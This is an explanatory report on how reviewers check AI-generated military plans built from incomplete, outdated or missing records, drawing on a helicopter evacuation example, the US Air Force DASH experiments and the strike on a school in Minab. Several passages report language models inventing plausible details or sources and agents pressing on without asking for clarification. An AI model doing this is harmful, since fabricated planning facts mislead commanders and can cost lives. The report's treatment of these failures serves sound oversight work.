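# Human checking of AI-generated military plans when the data are incomplete

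## What the software produces and what the reviewer has to check

Military staffs use software to plan where people and equipment go and when, such as by assigning aircraft to missions, ammunition to artillery units, and weapons to targets. The software produces a plan, which is a proposed set of actions that someone with authority still has to approve. A reviewer checks the plan before approval. These tools are a type of AI decision support system, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Decision Support Systems* defines as a tool that processes large volumes of data to generate recommendations for military decision-makers.

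Human checking matters because software can build a plan only from the records and rules it holds, and in war some of these are always missing, outdated or wrong. A gap is anything the plan depends on that is missing from the records, or is outdated or wrong in them. A plan with a serious gap can look exactly like a good one.

### A plan for three helicopters

Three helicopters must evacuate the patients from three aid stations within six hours. Each helicopter carries ten patients per lift. The software proposes one helicopter for each station.

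| Station | Patients | Round trip | Lifts needed | Time with one helicopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 h | 5 | 5 h |
| B | 40 | 1.25 h | 4 | 5 h |
| C | 30 | 1.75 h | 3 | 5.25 h |

The helicopters are the resources and the three evacuations are the tasks. An allocation assigns helicopters to evacuations, and a schedule adds start and finish times. The six-hour limit and the ten places per lift are constraints, which the plan must satisfy. Usually many plans satisfy the constraints, so the software also needs an objective, a quantity for ranking them. Here the objective is the time when the last helicopter finishes.

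By that measure, the plan is the best possible. The twelve lifts take 15.25 flying hours in total. Three helicopters can fly only 15 hours between them in five hours, so at least one must fly longer. Every trip lasts a whole number of quarter-hours, so the earliest possible finish is 5.25 hours, which leaves 45 minutes to spare.

Trips to C, however, depend on a forward refuelling point, a temporary fuel site close to the fighting. The plan is based on the point being open, but nobody has confirmed that it is, and the figures in the table would be the same if it were closed.

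Those figures come from the knowledge base: all the records, rules and default values from which the software builds a plan. For a real air campaign, it has to be very large. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists what a system would need to plan a day's air missions: the readiness of each airframe, the qualifications of each crew member, the weapons at each location down to the variant, and the fuel at each location along with the tanker aircraft to deliver it. All of this information exists somewhere in the US forces, but much of it is in the files of individual squadrons and ground crews. In the study's example, a target requires four AGM-158B cruise missiles, and the software finds two F-35 fighters that can carry two missiles each, and two available pilots. Their squadron may be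 the only one that knows whether those pilots hold a current qualification for the missile, and then somebody has to ask.

The reviewer also has to check the objective, because a plan is optimal only by a measure that somebody chose, and that measure may be a poor one. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls the American practice in Vietnam of tracking progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and a later study by General Douglas Kinnard found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the count was an effective metric. In the evacuation, judging plans by finishing time treats all 120 patients alike, but a plan that fetched the worst wounded first might be better even if it finished later.

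### Three kinds of planner

A mathematical optimiser represents the plan as a set of unknown numbers, such as how many trips each helicopter makes to each station. The constraints become inequalities, for example that trips to A must total at least five and that no helicopter may fly for more than six hours. The program then searches for the whole numbers that satisfy every inequality and give the best value of the objective. One standard method, branch and bound, begins by allowing fractions of a trip. This makes the problem easy to solve and gives a limit that no real plan can beat, here 15.25 hours shared equally, or about 5.08 hours per helicopter. The method then splits the problem into cases (helicopter 1 flies to A at most twice, or at least three times) and discards any case whose limit is no better than the best plan found so far. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco regard delivering weapons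 from bases to targets as the sort of problem that FedEx, UPS and Amazon already solve daily with scheduling algorithms, though they concede that UPS does not deliver in contested territory. An optimiser's result depends on every number entered being correct and, less obviously, on the list of constraints being complete. If nobody entered the refuelling point, the proof that 5.25 hours is the earliest finish remains valid, but it does not show whether a helicopter can get to C and back.

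A rule-based planner applies rules set down by experts and doctrine writers, for example that urgent patients go first, or that an aircraft may not start a trip without fuel for the return. Symbolic planners, a more general form, represent the situation as a list of facts and define each possible action by the facts that must hold before it and the facts that hold after it. The flight to C might require "helicopter at hospital" and "refuelling point open", and its effect would be ten more patients at the hospital. The program searches for a chain of actions that leads from the present facts to the goal. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) credits rule-based systems with high interpretability. This helps the reviewer, who can trace each step to a rule and a fact and look them up. But the planner takes the starting facts and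 the rules as given, so it can display "refuelling point open" without containing any evidence for it.

A language model writes the plan as text. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) described an early system of this kind in *COA-GPT*. They built it at the US Army Research Laboratory on OpenAI's GPT-4. Their prompt contained a condensed version of military doctrine, the mission, a description of the terrain with its river and four bridges, and a list of units with their types and coordinates. Within seconds the model returned several courses of action, the military term for possible ways to carry out a mission. Human evaluators then typed corrections, for example that both friendly aviation units should attack the enemy aviation unit directly, and the model revised the plan.

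Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II and reported that their system produced sound plans faster than the reinforcement-learning systems they compared it with. But the game supplied a list of every friendly and hostile unit on the map, so the experiment provides evidence about the system's speed and how it responds to correction, but very little about planning with incomplete data. Language models have become far more capable since, but they still have to start from what the staff supply. If the staff leave something out, a model may fill it in with whatever its training data make likely, in the same fluent prose as the rest of the plan.

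Practical systems can combine these methods, as in the architecture Park and colleagues propose. For instance, a language model might turn an officer's sentence into constraints for an optimiser. If the model misreads the sentence, it produces a wrong constraint, and the optimiser correctly solves a different problem from the one the officer described.

### Where such tools are in use

The US Defense Department owns the best-known platform, the Maven Smart System, and the data company Palantir supplies its software. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a single map display that combines drone video, satellite imagery and many other feeds; the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources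 in 2024. When a user selects a target, an algorithm can help with allocation on a small scale by proposing and ranking aircraft or other assets that might strike it, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, reports that Maven also has tools for creating, testing and prioritising whole courses of action.

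The number of Maven Smart System users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, during the conflict with Iran (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). From October 1, the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of its covered commands (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the Iran campaign (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). A strike in the same campaign hit a primary school in Minab.

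Logistics is further behind. Technical specialists working beside operations staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops, cargo and patients, built roughly 33 applications in the first two weeks of the war, Vincent reports in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026). One of them summarises the past day's aircraft movements and delays in about 15 seconds, a task that used to occupy four or five people for hours. Summarising what has happened is easier than proposing what should happen next. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, acknowledged in remarks reported by Harper that the department is good at tactical uses but "not good at" understanding its whole data architecture, or at integrating its supply chains and logistics into it.

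The war also kept changing the facts that logistics planners need. DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) describes how the command rerouted aircraft through alternative airfields and spread its fuel over more storage sites. Each of these changes can make a fuel record out of date.

The US Air Force has long built its daily orders for air operations with the Theater Battle Management Core System, which it first fielded in 2000–2001. It has deployed a successor, KRADOS, at selected operations centres, and has other tools for narrower jobs such as crew scheduling and airlift planning. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no system that manages the whole air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process that turns a commander's guidance into a day of missions. The systems they propose for that cycle and for ammunition resupply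 do not yet exist.

### Approving, intervening and ordering

What a reviewer can do about a bad plan depends on whether the system waits for approval. "Human in the loop" usually means that the system waits until a person approves. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe Maven working this way in the Army's artillery process, where it passes target information and fire orders to the guns once a human approves. "Human on the loop" means that the system proceeds unless a person steps in. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, for example, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators have activated that mode. A system of this second kind can therefore carry out a plan before the reviewer has finished checking it.

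Most planning tools produce plans for a human to approve. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes decision support, where a human uses an AI system to make a decision, from physical control, such as guiding a missile in its final approach or steering a swarm of drones. Its examples of decision support include planning resupply, pairing weapons with artillery targets, and responding to mass casualties. The helicopter plan belongs in the last of these categories.

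A recommendation also differs from an order, which obliges units to act. Air planners keep the two in separate documents. The master air attack plan, which they finish about 24 hours before the flying day, sets out which aircraft and weapons go to which targets and in what sequence. The air tasking order, 12 hours later, turns this into instructions to units, with call signs, times, routes, radio frequencies and the tanker from which each aircraft refuels. People who write the order by hand or check its details have another chance to notice that the plan cannot work.

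Automation shortens that interval. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to produce the allocation in minutes, so the stage might take a few hours with review instead of the current 12 to 18. They also expect writing the order to become close to a push-button operation. In Maven's artillery process, one approval already sends the order. When no slow step follows approval, the reviewer has to finish the check before approving.

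In the helicopter case, the software's table is a recommendation. It becomes an order when the commander approves it and the crews receive their tasks, and no helicopter leaves without that approval.

### The order of the review

Before looking at a plan, the reviewer needs to know that the tool suits the job. Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to ask how well defined the system's scope is, because a tool that worked under one set of conditions may fail under others. The review itself then has four steps.

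The reviewer starts with the inputs, because every later step relies on them. Park and colleagues warn that if the staff misjudge what the enemy will do, the manoeuvre plan based on that estimate may also fail, however carefully it was built. For the evacuation, the reviewer asks where the patient counts and trip times came from, how old they are, and who last heard from the refuelling point.

The next check is whether the plan is feasible, meaning that it satisfies all its constraints if the inputs are right. Much of this is arithmetic that a computer does well, such as confirming that twelve lifts carry 120 patients and that 5.25 hours is less than six.

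The reviewer then asks which of the remaining gaps matter. Some unconfirmed facts would not affect the plan whichever way they turned out, so the time left should go to checking the ones that could make it fail or make a different plan better. Here the refuelling point is the obvious one to check, since every trip to C depends on it.

Finally, the reviewer decides whether to approve the plan, change it, wait for a missing fact, or reject it. Waiting uses some of the six hours that the helicopters need. The slowest part of the schedule has 45 minutes of slack, so holding all three aircraft for an hour to get an answer about the refuelling point would make this plan late.

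## How missing data produces a plausible but wrong plan

Planning software needs a value for every quantity in its calculations, so it uses a substitute when the records do not supply one. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* notes that classical planning methods assume complete and correct information about the world. In the evacuation, the software counted the refuelling point as open although no report had come from there.

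### Five kinds of gap

The simplest gap is a missing value. A supply database may list a fuel truck but leave the amount of fuel on board blank. An optimiser cannot calculate with a blank, so the program either stops or inserts a number, such as the capacity of a full tank. A search for empty fields would find the gap only if it ran before the program inserted the number.

A stale record is harder to spot than a missing one because the field is filled in. For example, the records may still rate a bridge for 70-ton tanks after shelling cracked a pier overnight. Unless someone has written a rule about the age of records, the software treats yesterday's rating the same as one from five minutes ago.

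A plan can violate a constraint that is missing from the data even when every record is correct. Suppose a host nation bans ammunition convoys from a town and nobody enters the ban. The software has no blank field to fill, and its search includes plans that break the ban. Including them cannot lower the best score and may raise it. If the road through the town is the fastest, the optimiser will choose it. A missing constraint is therefore more likely to spoil an optimised plan than a plan picked at random.

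Sometimes an object is missing from the records altogether, like a field hospital that moved in yesterday or an anti-aircraft battery that nobody has located. Checking the records for blank fields won't reveal it, because it has no entry, and the planner treats its location as unoccupied.

The last kind of missing data is a fact held in a system that the planner cannot read. For example, perhaps only the pilots' squadron has their missile qualifications on file. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversaw the US Air Force's command-and-control programmes, counted incompatible data formats among his toughest problems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. The plan is affected just as it would be if nobody had the fact, but a reviewer can often get it with a phone call. Accounts of the strike on the school in Minab also mention disconnected databases.

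### The closed-world assumption

Many programs apply the closed-world assumption to facts that are either true or false, such as whether a road has mines on it. They treat a statement as false unless the records show it to be true. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gives the example of an airline's database. If he finds no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, he concludes that it does not.

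Under the opposite rule, the open-world assumption, anything unrecorded is treated as unknown. Reiter showed the difference with a table of four teachers and their students. When a user asks which teachers do not teach student B, an open-world program returns an empty list, because the table doesn't rule out any of them teaching B. A closed-world program returns the two teachers who have no entry with B.

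The closed-world assumption saves a great deal of recording, since an airline would otherwise have to list every pair of cities that each flight does not connect. Reiter warned that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain", though he thought that most applications justified this. An airline's timetable does, because a flight exists only if the airline schedules it. For the same reason, the assumption is much safer for a headquarters' list of its own orders than for its map of the ground ahead, where there may be minefields that nobody has recorded.

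Many symbolic planners use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which includes the closed-world assumption. *Grounding Predicates through Actions* (2021) and *Automated planning with ontologies under coherence update semantics (Extended Version)* (2025) both explain that, under this assumption, any fact missing from the description of a situation counts as false.

Missing data can make a plan too bold or too cautious, depending on how the facts are recorded. Suppose the evacuation planner has a list of outages and counts a refuelling point as open unless it is listed. The list is empty, so the planner counts the point as open. If the rule instead required a message confirming that the point was open, the same lack of news would make the planner count it as closed, and no helicopter would take the short route to C. The planner's conclusion therefore depends on a programmer's choice,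 perhaps made years earlier, to record outages rather than openings.

The assumption also handles partial knowledge badly. A scout may report that either the north road or the south road is mined without knowing which. The report does not prove that the north road is mined, so that road counts as clear, and so does the south road for the same reason. Reiter pointed out that such conclusions contradict the database. He also proved that this contradiction cannot arise in a consistent database that excludes such either-or statements, but the scout's report cannot be entered in that kind of database as he gave it.

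Planning software can instead distinguish between safe and weak plans. *Planning with Incomplete Information* defines a safe plan as one that is guaranteed to reach its goal, and a weak plan as one that may reach it if the unknown facts turn out to be favourable. In the paper's example, turning on a car's engine is no longer a safe plan if the planner has no information about petrol. The evacuation plan is also weak, but closed-world software presents it as safe.

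*Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* describes a planning language that leaves unknown facts unknown, and argues that planning with it is no more complex than ordinary closed-world planning. The method doesn't assume that the information is complete, but it still assumes that the recorded facts are correct, so an outdated record would do as much damage as before.

### Ten late patients

Suppose the refuelling point is in fact closed. The helicopter serving C then has to refuel further back, so each round trip takes 2.5 hours.

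| Return from C | Refuelling point open | Refuelling point closed |
|---|---|---|
| First lift | 1.75 h | 2.5 h |
| Second lift | 3.5 h | 5 h |
| Third lift | 5.25 h | 7.5 h |

If the crews fly the plan as written, only two lifts from C finish within six hours, and the last ten patients arrive an hour and a half late. The other two helicopters can't help because they finish their own stations after five hours, and the remaining hour is too short for a trip to C.

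The patients are late because of a gap in the data. Three helicopters could still have met the deadline if the software had used the right trip time from the start. One would fly twice to C and once to A, taking 6 hours. The second would fly once to C, once to A and twice to B, also in 6 hours, and the third would make the remaining three trips to A and two to B in 5.5 hours.

Any of the five kinds of gap could lie behind the same wrong plan.

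| Kind of gap | How the plan comes to rely on the refuelling point |
|---|---|
| Missing value | The point's status is blank, and the software fills in "open" |
| Stale record | The point was open yesterday and closed this morning |
| Missing constraint | Nobody entered the rule that trips to C need fuel on the way |
| Absent object | An enemy battery that has no record now covers the point |
| Fact in an unreadable system | The fuel unit logged the closure in its own database |

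### Defaults and averages

A default value is a figure set in advance for use when the real one is unavailable, such as fifteen minutes to load a helicopter. Planners need defaults because no staff can measure everything. But a default usually describes normal conditions, which may not hold near the fighting. Once entered in a data field, it also looks like a measurement unless the software marks it as a default.

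Other tools estimate a missing value from similar cases, often by taking an average. This can fail even when the past cases are accurate. Suppose the refuelling point has been open on four days out of five. The average round trip to C is then 1.9 hours, so three lifts would take 5.7 hours, which meets the limit. But on any actual day, three lifts take either 5.25 hours, if the point is open, or 7.5 hours, if it is closed.

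David Ware, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a targeting model trained on historical information would be biased towards it. The model's estimates will not fit an opponent who has changed tactics since the data were collected.

### Data that an opponent hides

How wrong an estimate from similar cases can be depends on why the value is missing. The statistician Donald Rubin set out when an analyst may ignore the reason, and his distinctions are now called missing completely at random (MCAR), missing at random (MAR) and missing not at random (MNAR). *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates each with the example of a weighing scale.

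Data are missing completely at random if every value had the same chance of going missing, as when a scale's batteries run out. They are missing at random, a confusing name, if the chance differs only between groups that the analyst can identify from the recorded data. For example, the scale may fail more often on soft surfaces, but the analyst knows which surface it stood on and can compare weighings made on the same surface. Data are missing not at random if the chance varies for reasons the analyst does not know. One such reason is the missing value itself, as when the scale fails more often with heavy objects.

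*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) showed that ignoring why data are missing is guaranteed to give correct inferences only if the data are at least missing at random and some further technical conditions hold. Military data can meet this standard. If a receiver breaks down and loses an hour of satellite images, the loss has nothing to do with what the images showed. Forests hide vehicles better than open ground does, but the staff know where the forests are and can allow for it. The data do not meet the standard when an opponent hides his weapons, because he takes most care to hide the ones that matter most, so their value is the reason they are missing.

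Suppose an enemy has ten anti-aircraft batteries. Six are old, reach 20 kilometres and switch on their radars regularly, so the staff know their positions and range. The other four are new, reach 60 kilometres and keep their radars off, so the staff know roughly where they are but not what type they are. If the software fills in the missing ranges with the average of the known ones, it gives the four new batteries a range of 20 kilometres instead of 60. A flight path that passes 30 kilometres from them then looks safe but is well inside their range.

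More data of the same sort, such as further sightings of old batteries, would only make the 20-kilometre range look better established. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends finding out more about why the values are missing, or running what-if analyses to see how much the result changes. The staff could recalculate the flight path with a range of 60 kilometres for every battery they have not identified.

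The same problem can arise with a force's own reports. Suppose that 80 of 100 supply points are working and that enemy attacks have shut the other 20. Nine in ten of the working points send their evening report, but only three in ten of the closed ones do. The staff receive 78 reports, 72 of them (92 percent) from working points. Of the 22 points that sent nothing, only 8 (36 percent) are working. Software that assumed these 22 were like the points that reported would be wrong about most of them. The fighting that closes a nearby refuelling point may also stop it from reporting.

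### Invented detail

A language model can also fill a gap by inventing a likely detail. In the evacuation, it might write that the helicopter refuels on the way to C, because evacuation plans often contain such a sentence.

*WARBENCH* (2026) tested language models on military decisions while removing increasing amounts of tactical information. Small losses did little harm, and Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, dropped only slightly from its initial score of 0.84. As more information was removed, the quality of the models' decisions collapsed, and they did not consistently choose cautious strategies or ask for clarification. Contradictory intelligence did even more harm. One model scored 0.74 with 40 percent of the information missing but did much worse at the equivalent level of contradiction, so an opponent may gain more by planting false reports than by hiding information. The benchmark dates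 from March 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, so the scores may no longer be representative.

Tests of general-purpose AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, have found a similar problem. *LHAW* (2026) examined failures across 33 tasks and sorted the missing information into goals, constraints, inputs and context. When context was missing, agents made systematically incorrect assumptions. The paper also scored each removable piece of information by how critical it was and how easily an agent could guess it. The status of the refuelling point would be both critical and hard to guess, since the plan depends on it and nothing else in the briefing reveals it.

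In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents rarely stopped when the researchers removed a constraint from their instructions. Only 2.9 percent of 138 such runs lacked a final action. Missing constraints also led agents to expose sensitive data more often than any other type of omission. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that a model had everything it needed just because it finished a plan.

### The Air Force experiments

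The US Air Force has compared AI planning tools with human crews in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week event in Las Vegas, software teams build tools for part of the battle-management process, and military operators test them.

The DASH-2 experiment, in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon system for an identified target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do the job without AI, then wrote their tools and tested them in 45-minute simulations. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that the AI generated ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds,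 while human staff took about 16 minutes to generate three. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiment, told DefenseScoop that the gain in speed was sixteen-fold, which is much less than Claude's figures imply, though he may have been measuring something different.

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as humans. For one tool, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30 percent of a set that size were invalid, a reviewer would have to weed out about 90 bad options for each problem.

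Claude described the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor although the weather was cloudy. The tool seems to have lacked a constraint linking weather to sensor type, so it could have made this mistake even with correct data on both. Claude blamed the two-week schedule for leaving too little time to build in checks. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools also sometimes failed to recognise a particular message, which meant the information reached the system in a form the software could not use.

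DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The task was now to generate whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft to new bases or protecting a disabled Navy ship. The tools took less than a minute, and Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best of them produced options that were 97 percent "viable and tactically valid". The human crews typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met the standard.

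The comparison put the humans at a disadvantage. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, the organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training and put the crews under time pressure. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. The scenario used unclassified approximations of the networks and data the crews knew. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the humans often forgot or misremembered. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. In his team's framework, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

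The most important caveat for the problem of incomplete data is that the company behind the winning tool prepared the data first. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the company had put all the data into a standard form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the narrative documents for the software. Richards and Arrington (2026) also stress this preparation in *The Machine Staff*, along with the short length of the trial. They describe a valid plan as essentially one that could work within constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. The 97 percent figure is good evidence that software can satisfy such constraints when people have prepared its data well, but it is little evidence of how the same tool would perform with the records of a real headquarters, which nobody may have had time to clean.

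The organisers of a wargame also decide what counts as true. If the briefing gives a missile a certain chance of hitting its target, they can treat that figure as correct, while in a war the missile may perform differently. DASH-3 included airfield closures and delays caused by weather, but Henley explains that the simulation could not fully represent weather, so human operators introduced these events by hand. The participants were therefore told about the closures, whereas the evacuation goes wrong because nobody has reported a closure to the planner.

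The task was longer in the 2026 events. In May, an experiment called MASH linked three kinds of tool in sequence. The first recommended possible actions against a target, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to those actions, and the third added the supporting forces needed for a full course of action. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that one captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six. She does not give a validity rate. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, published in July, Ohlund said the data were still being analyzed.

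Validity matters more in a chain of tools, because each tool's output is the next one's input. If three tools were each right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 73 percent of the time.

Another DASH in July 2026 again used tools for recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action, according to a caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The rules of engagement changed during the exercise, which would test whether a tool can keep up with such changes. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, again gives no validity rate. In it, Ohlund says that the series is moving towards "complex, ambiguous problems" with no perfect answer. None of these accounts describes a trial in which the organisers secretly removed or falsified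 records to see whether the tools or their operators would notice.

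## Checking the records behind the plan

The organisers of the Air Force experiments supplied the data and could decide that they were true, but a reviewer in a real headquarters cannot be sure that the data are true. The first step of the review is therefore to trace the plan back to its records and find out who observed each fact, when, and whether anyone else can confirm it.

### Listing what the plan needs

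For each action in the plan, the reviewer lists every fact that must be true for it to work or be permissible. A flight to C needs a serviceable helicopter, a crew, fuel along the route, somewhere to land and patients who are ready to travel. A strike needs a building at the given coordinates that is still used for the military purpose on file, with no protected site close enough to be damaged.

When listing the facts to check, it is better to start from the action than from the database, because the database has no entry for a fact that nobody recorded. "Fuel on the way to C" belongs on the list even if the software has no field for it.

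How the reviewer finds the matching records depends on the type of planner. The reviewer can export an optimiser's input tables and trace a rule-based planner's steps back to their facts. Language models are harder to check because a model that invents a fuel stop may also invent a source for it. The reviewer should look for each statement of the plan in the documents that the staff gave the model, and list as unsupported any statement that isn't there.

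For each fact, the reviewer then notes its origin, the date of the last observation and what the record leaves out. For the evacuation, the list might look like this:

| Fact the plan needs | Origin | Last observation | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 patients at A | Radio message from the station's doctor | 40 minutes ago | People wounded since then |
| Ten patients per lift | Aircraft manual | Fixed by the design | Stretchers, which take more room than seats |
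| Round trip to C takes 1.75 h | Log of an earlier flight | Yesterday | Whether there is still fuel on the way |
| Three helicopters fit to fly | Maintenance officer | This morning | Damage on later flights |
| Refuelling point open | No entry in the list of outages | None | Closures that nobody reported |

All five facts may look equally reliable on the planner's screen, but the table shows that nobody has ever observed the last one.

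### Origin, date and coverage

The origin of a record is the person or sensor that first observed the fact. An entry such as "source: logistics database" shows only where the software got the record, so the reviewer has to trace it back further, to the original observation. Some records trace back only to a default value or another program's guess, which means no observation supports them, even if they look official.

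Dates are easy to misread because a record can have several. Suppose a satellite photographs a warehouse in March 2019 and an analyst labels it an ammunition store in June. In 2024 a technician copies the entry into a new database, and in January 2026 a clerk corrects the spelling of the town. The screen may now show "last updated January 2026", but the date that matters is March 2019, because nobody has looked at the warehouse since then.

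Reviewing a record makes it more current only if the review includes a new observation. An officer who opens a warehouse's entry, sees nothing odd and marks it as reviewed has learned nothing new about the warehouse. A new photograph does not help either if the analyst attaches it to the old label without checking whether the label still fits.

Coverage is what an observation could have shown. An overhead image shows roofs, walls and vehicles, but often not who uses a building. A picture of a school taken during the holidays shows an empty yard. A search of a no-strike list, which names sites that forces must not attack, can find only the sites that somebody has entered.

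### Setting an age limit

An age limit is how old a record can get before the staff need a fresh observation to rely on it. To set one, they need to know how fast the facts change and how many wrong records they can accept.

Suppose that 2 percent of sites change their use each year. This rate is hypothetical. If changes happen at a constant rate r, the share of records that are wrong after t years is 1 − e^(−rt). For records seven years old, this is 1 − e^(−0.14), or 0.131, so about 131 of 1,000 records are wrong. (Simply multiplying 2 percent by seven gives 140, which is slightly too many because it counts a site that changes twice as two wrong records.)

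The same formula gives an age limit of −ln(1 − p)/r if the staff can accept a share p of wrong records. The table compares the buildings with forward refuelling points, assuming, also hypothetically, that a point stays open for five days on average.

| Acceptable share of wrong records | Limit for the use of a building | Limit for an open refuelling point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.6 years | 6 hours |
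| 1 percent | 6 months | 1.2 hours |
| 0.1 percent | 18 days | 7 minutes |

It therefore makes little sense to set a single limit for the whole knowledge base. The staff also need stricter limits where an error would kill people than where it would waste a lorry's journey. For facts that change within hours, one confirmation may not be enough. Even if the fuel unit reports at take-off that its fuel point is open, there is about a 4 percent chance that the point will close before the last lift returns from C, so the crew should ask again before each trip.

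The staff can measure the rate of change instead of guessing it. They could draw 200 seven-year-old records at random, obtain new images and count the sites that have changed. If 26 had changed, or 13 percent, the yearly rate would be −ln(0.87)/7, or about 2 percent. With a sample that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.8 percent. A cautious staff would use the higher figure, which would shorten the six-month limit to just over four months.

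The formula has weaknesses. Rates of change differ between kinds of site and rise in wartime, when armies disperse and civilians move into empty buildings. If the rate rose to 20 percent a year, a six-month-old record would have a 9.5 percent chance of being wrong instead of 1 percent. Some changes also matter far more than others. A barracks that becomes a clinic is no longer a lawful target, but one that becomes a depot may still be.

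When a record passes its age limit, the staff should recheck it rather than delete it. Under the closed-world assumption, the planner treats anything not on record as false, so deleting an old minefield report would make it treat the road as clear.

### Finding an independent source

An independent source does not draw on the records being checked. Suppose that 131 of 1,000 records are wrong, and the staff compare all 1,000 with fresh observations that reveal nine in ten of the errors. About 13 errors would remain. If the staff instead used a second database copied from these records, the two would agree on every entry and all 131 errors would remain.

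To test whether two sources are independent, the reviewer traces each back to its origin and checks whether they share one. Two reports based on the same drone video count as one observation. An analyst's judgment can also lose its independence. Someone who reads "ammunition store" before opening a new image will tend to see one, so it is better to provide the image without the label and ask what the building is.

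Reviewers rarely have time to confirm every record, so they should start with those that, if wrong, would make the plan fail or harm people it should not harm. In the evacuation, the reviewer could radio the fuel unit or ask a pilot who landed there that morning. Checking a display at the supply headquarters would not help if it uses the same list of outages.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Most of the dead were children. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. According to people briefed on the investigation, officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the strike's coordinates using outdated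 data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. American forces were attacking a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the school building had once belonged to that base.

Satellite images showed that the school had been separated from the base, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. In images from 2013, the two are parts of one compound. By 2016, there was a fence between them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

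An American analyst flagged changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool had no link to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which still classified the building as a naval facility.

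The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, about three years after the fence first appears in CNN's images. The classification seems to have been older than the imagery, since it described the site as it was before 2016. Newer imagery would have helped, but a careful look at the old imagery might have been enough to show that the classification was out of date.

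Commanders reportedly also had a more general warning. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites an earlier CNN report that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as repeated alerts, built into the target-development platform, to re-verify old intelligence.

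The New Arab and Common Dreams both took the story from CNN, so they do not confirm it independently. The preliminary finding of American responsibility has somewhat better support. The Washington Post (2026) got its own confirmation from a US official and a person familiar with the targeting, although readers cannot tell whether the same people also spoke to The New York Times.

The alerts could show that a record was old, but not that this building had become a school. Staff could have learned that from the analyst's note, if anyone had found it. Staff who acted on the alerts by getting a current image or searching the other intelligence systems would have had a good chance of discovering the fence, the children or the note.

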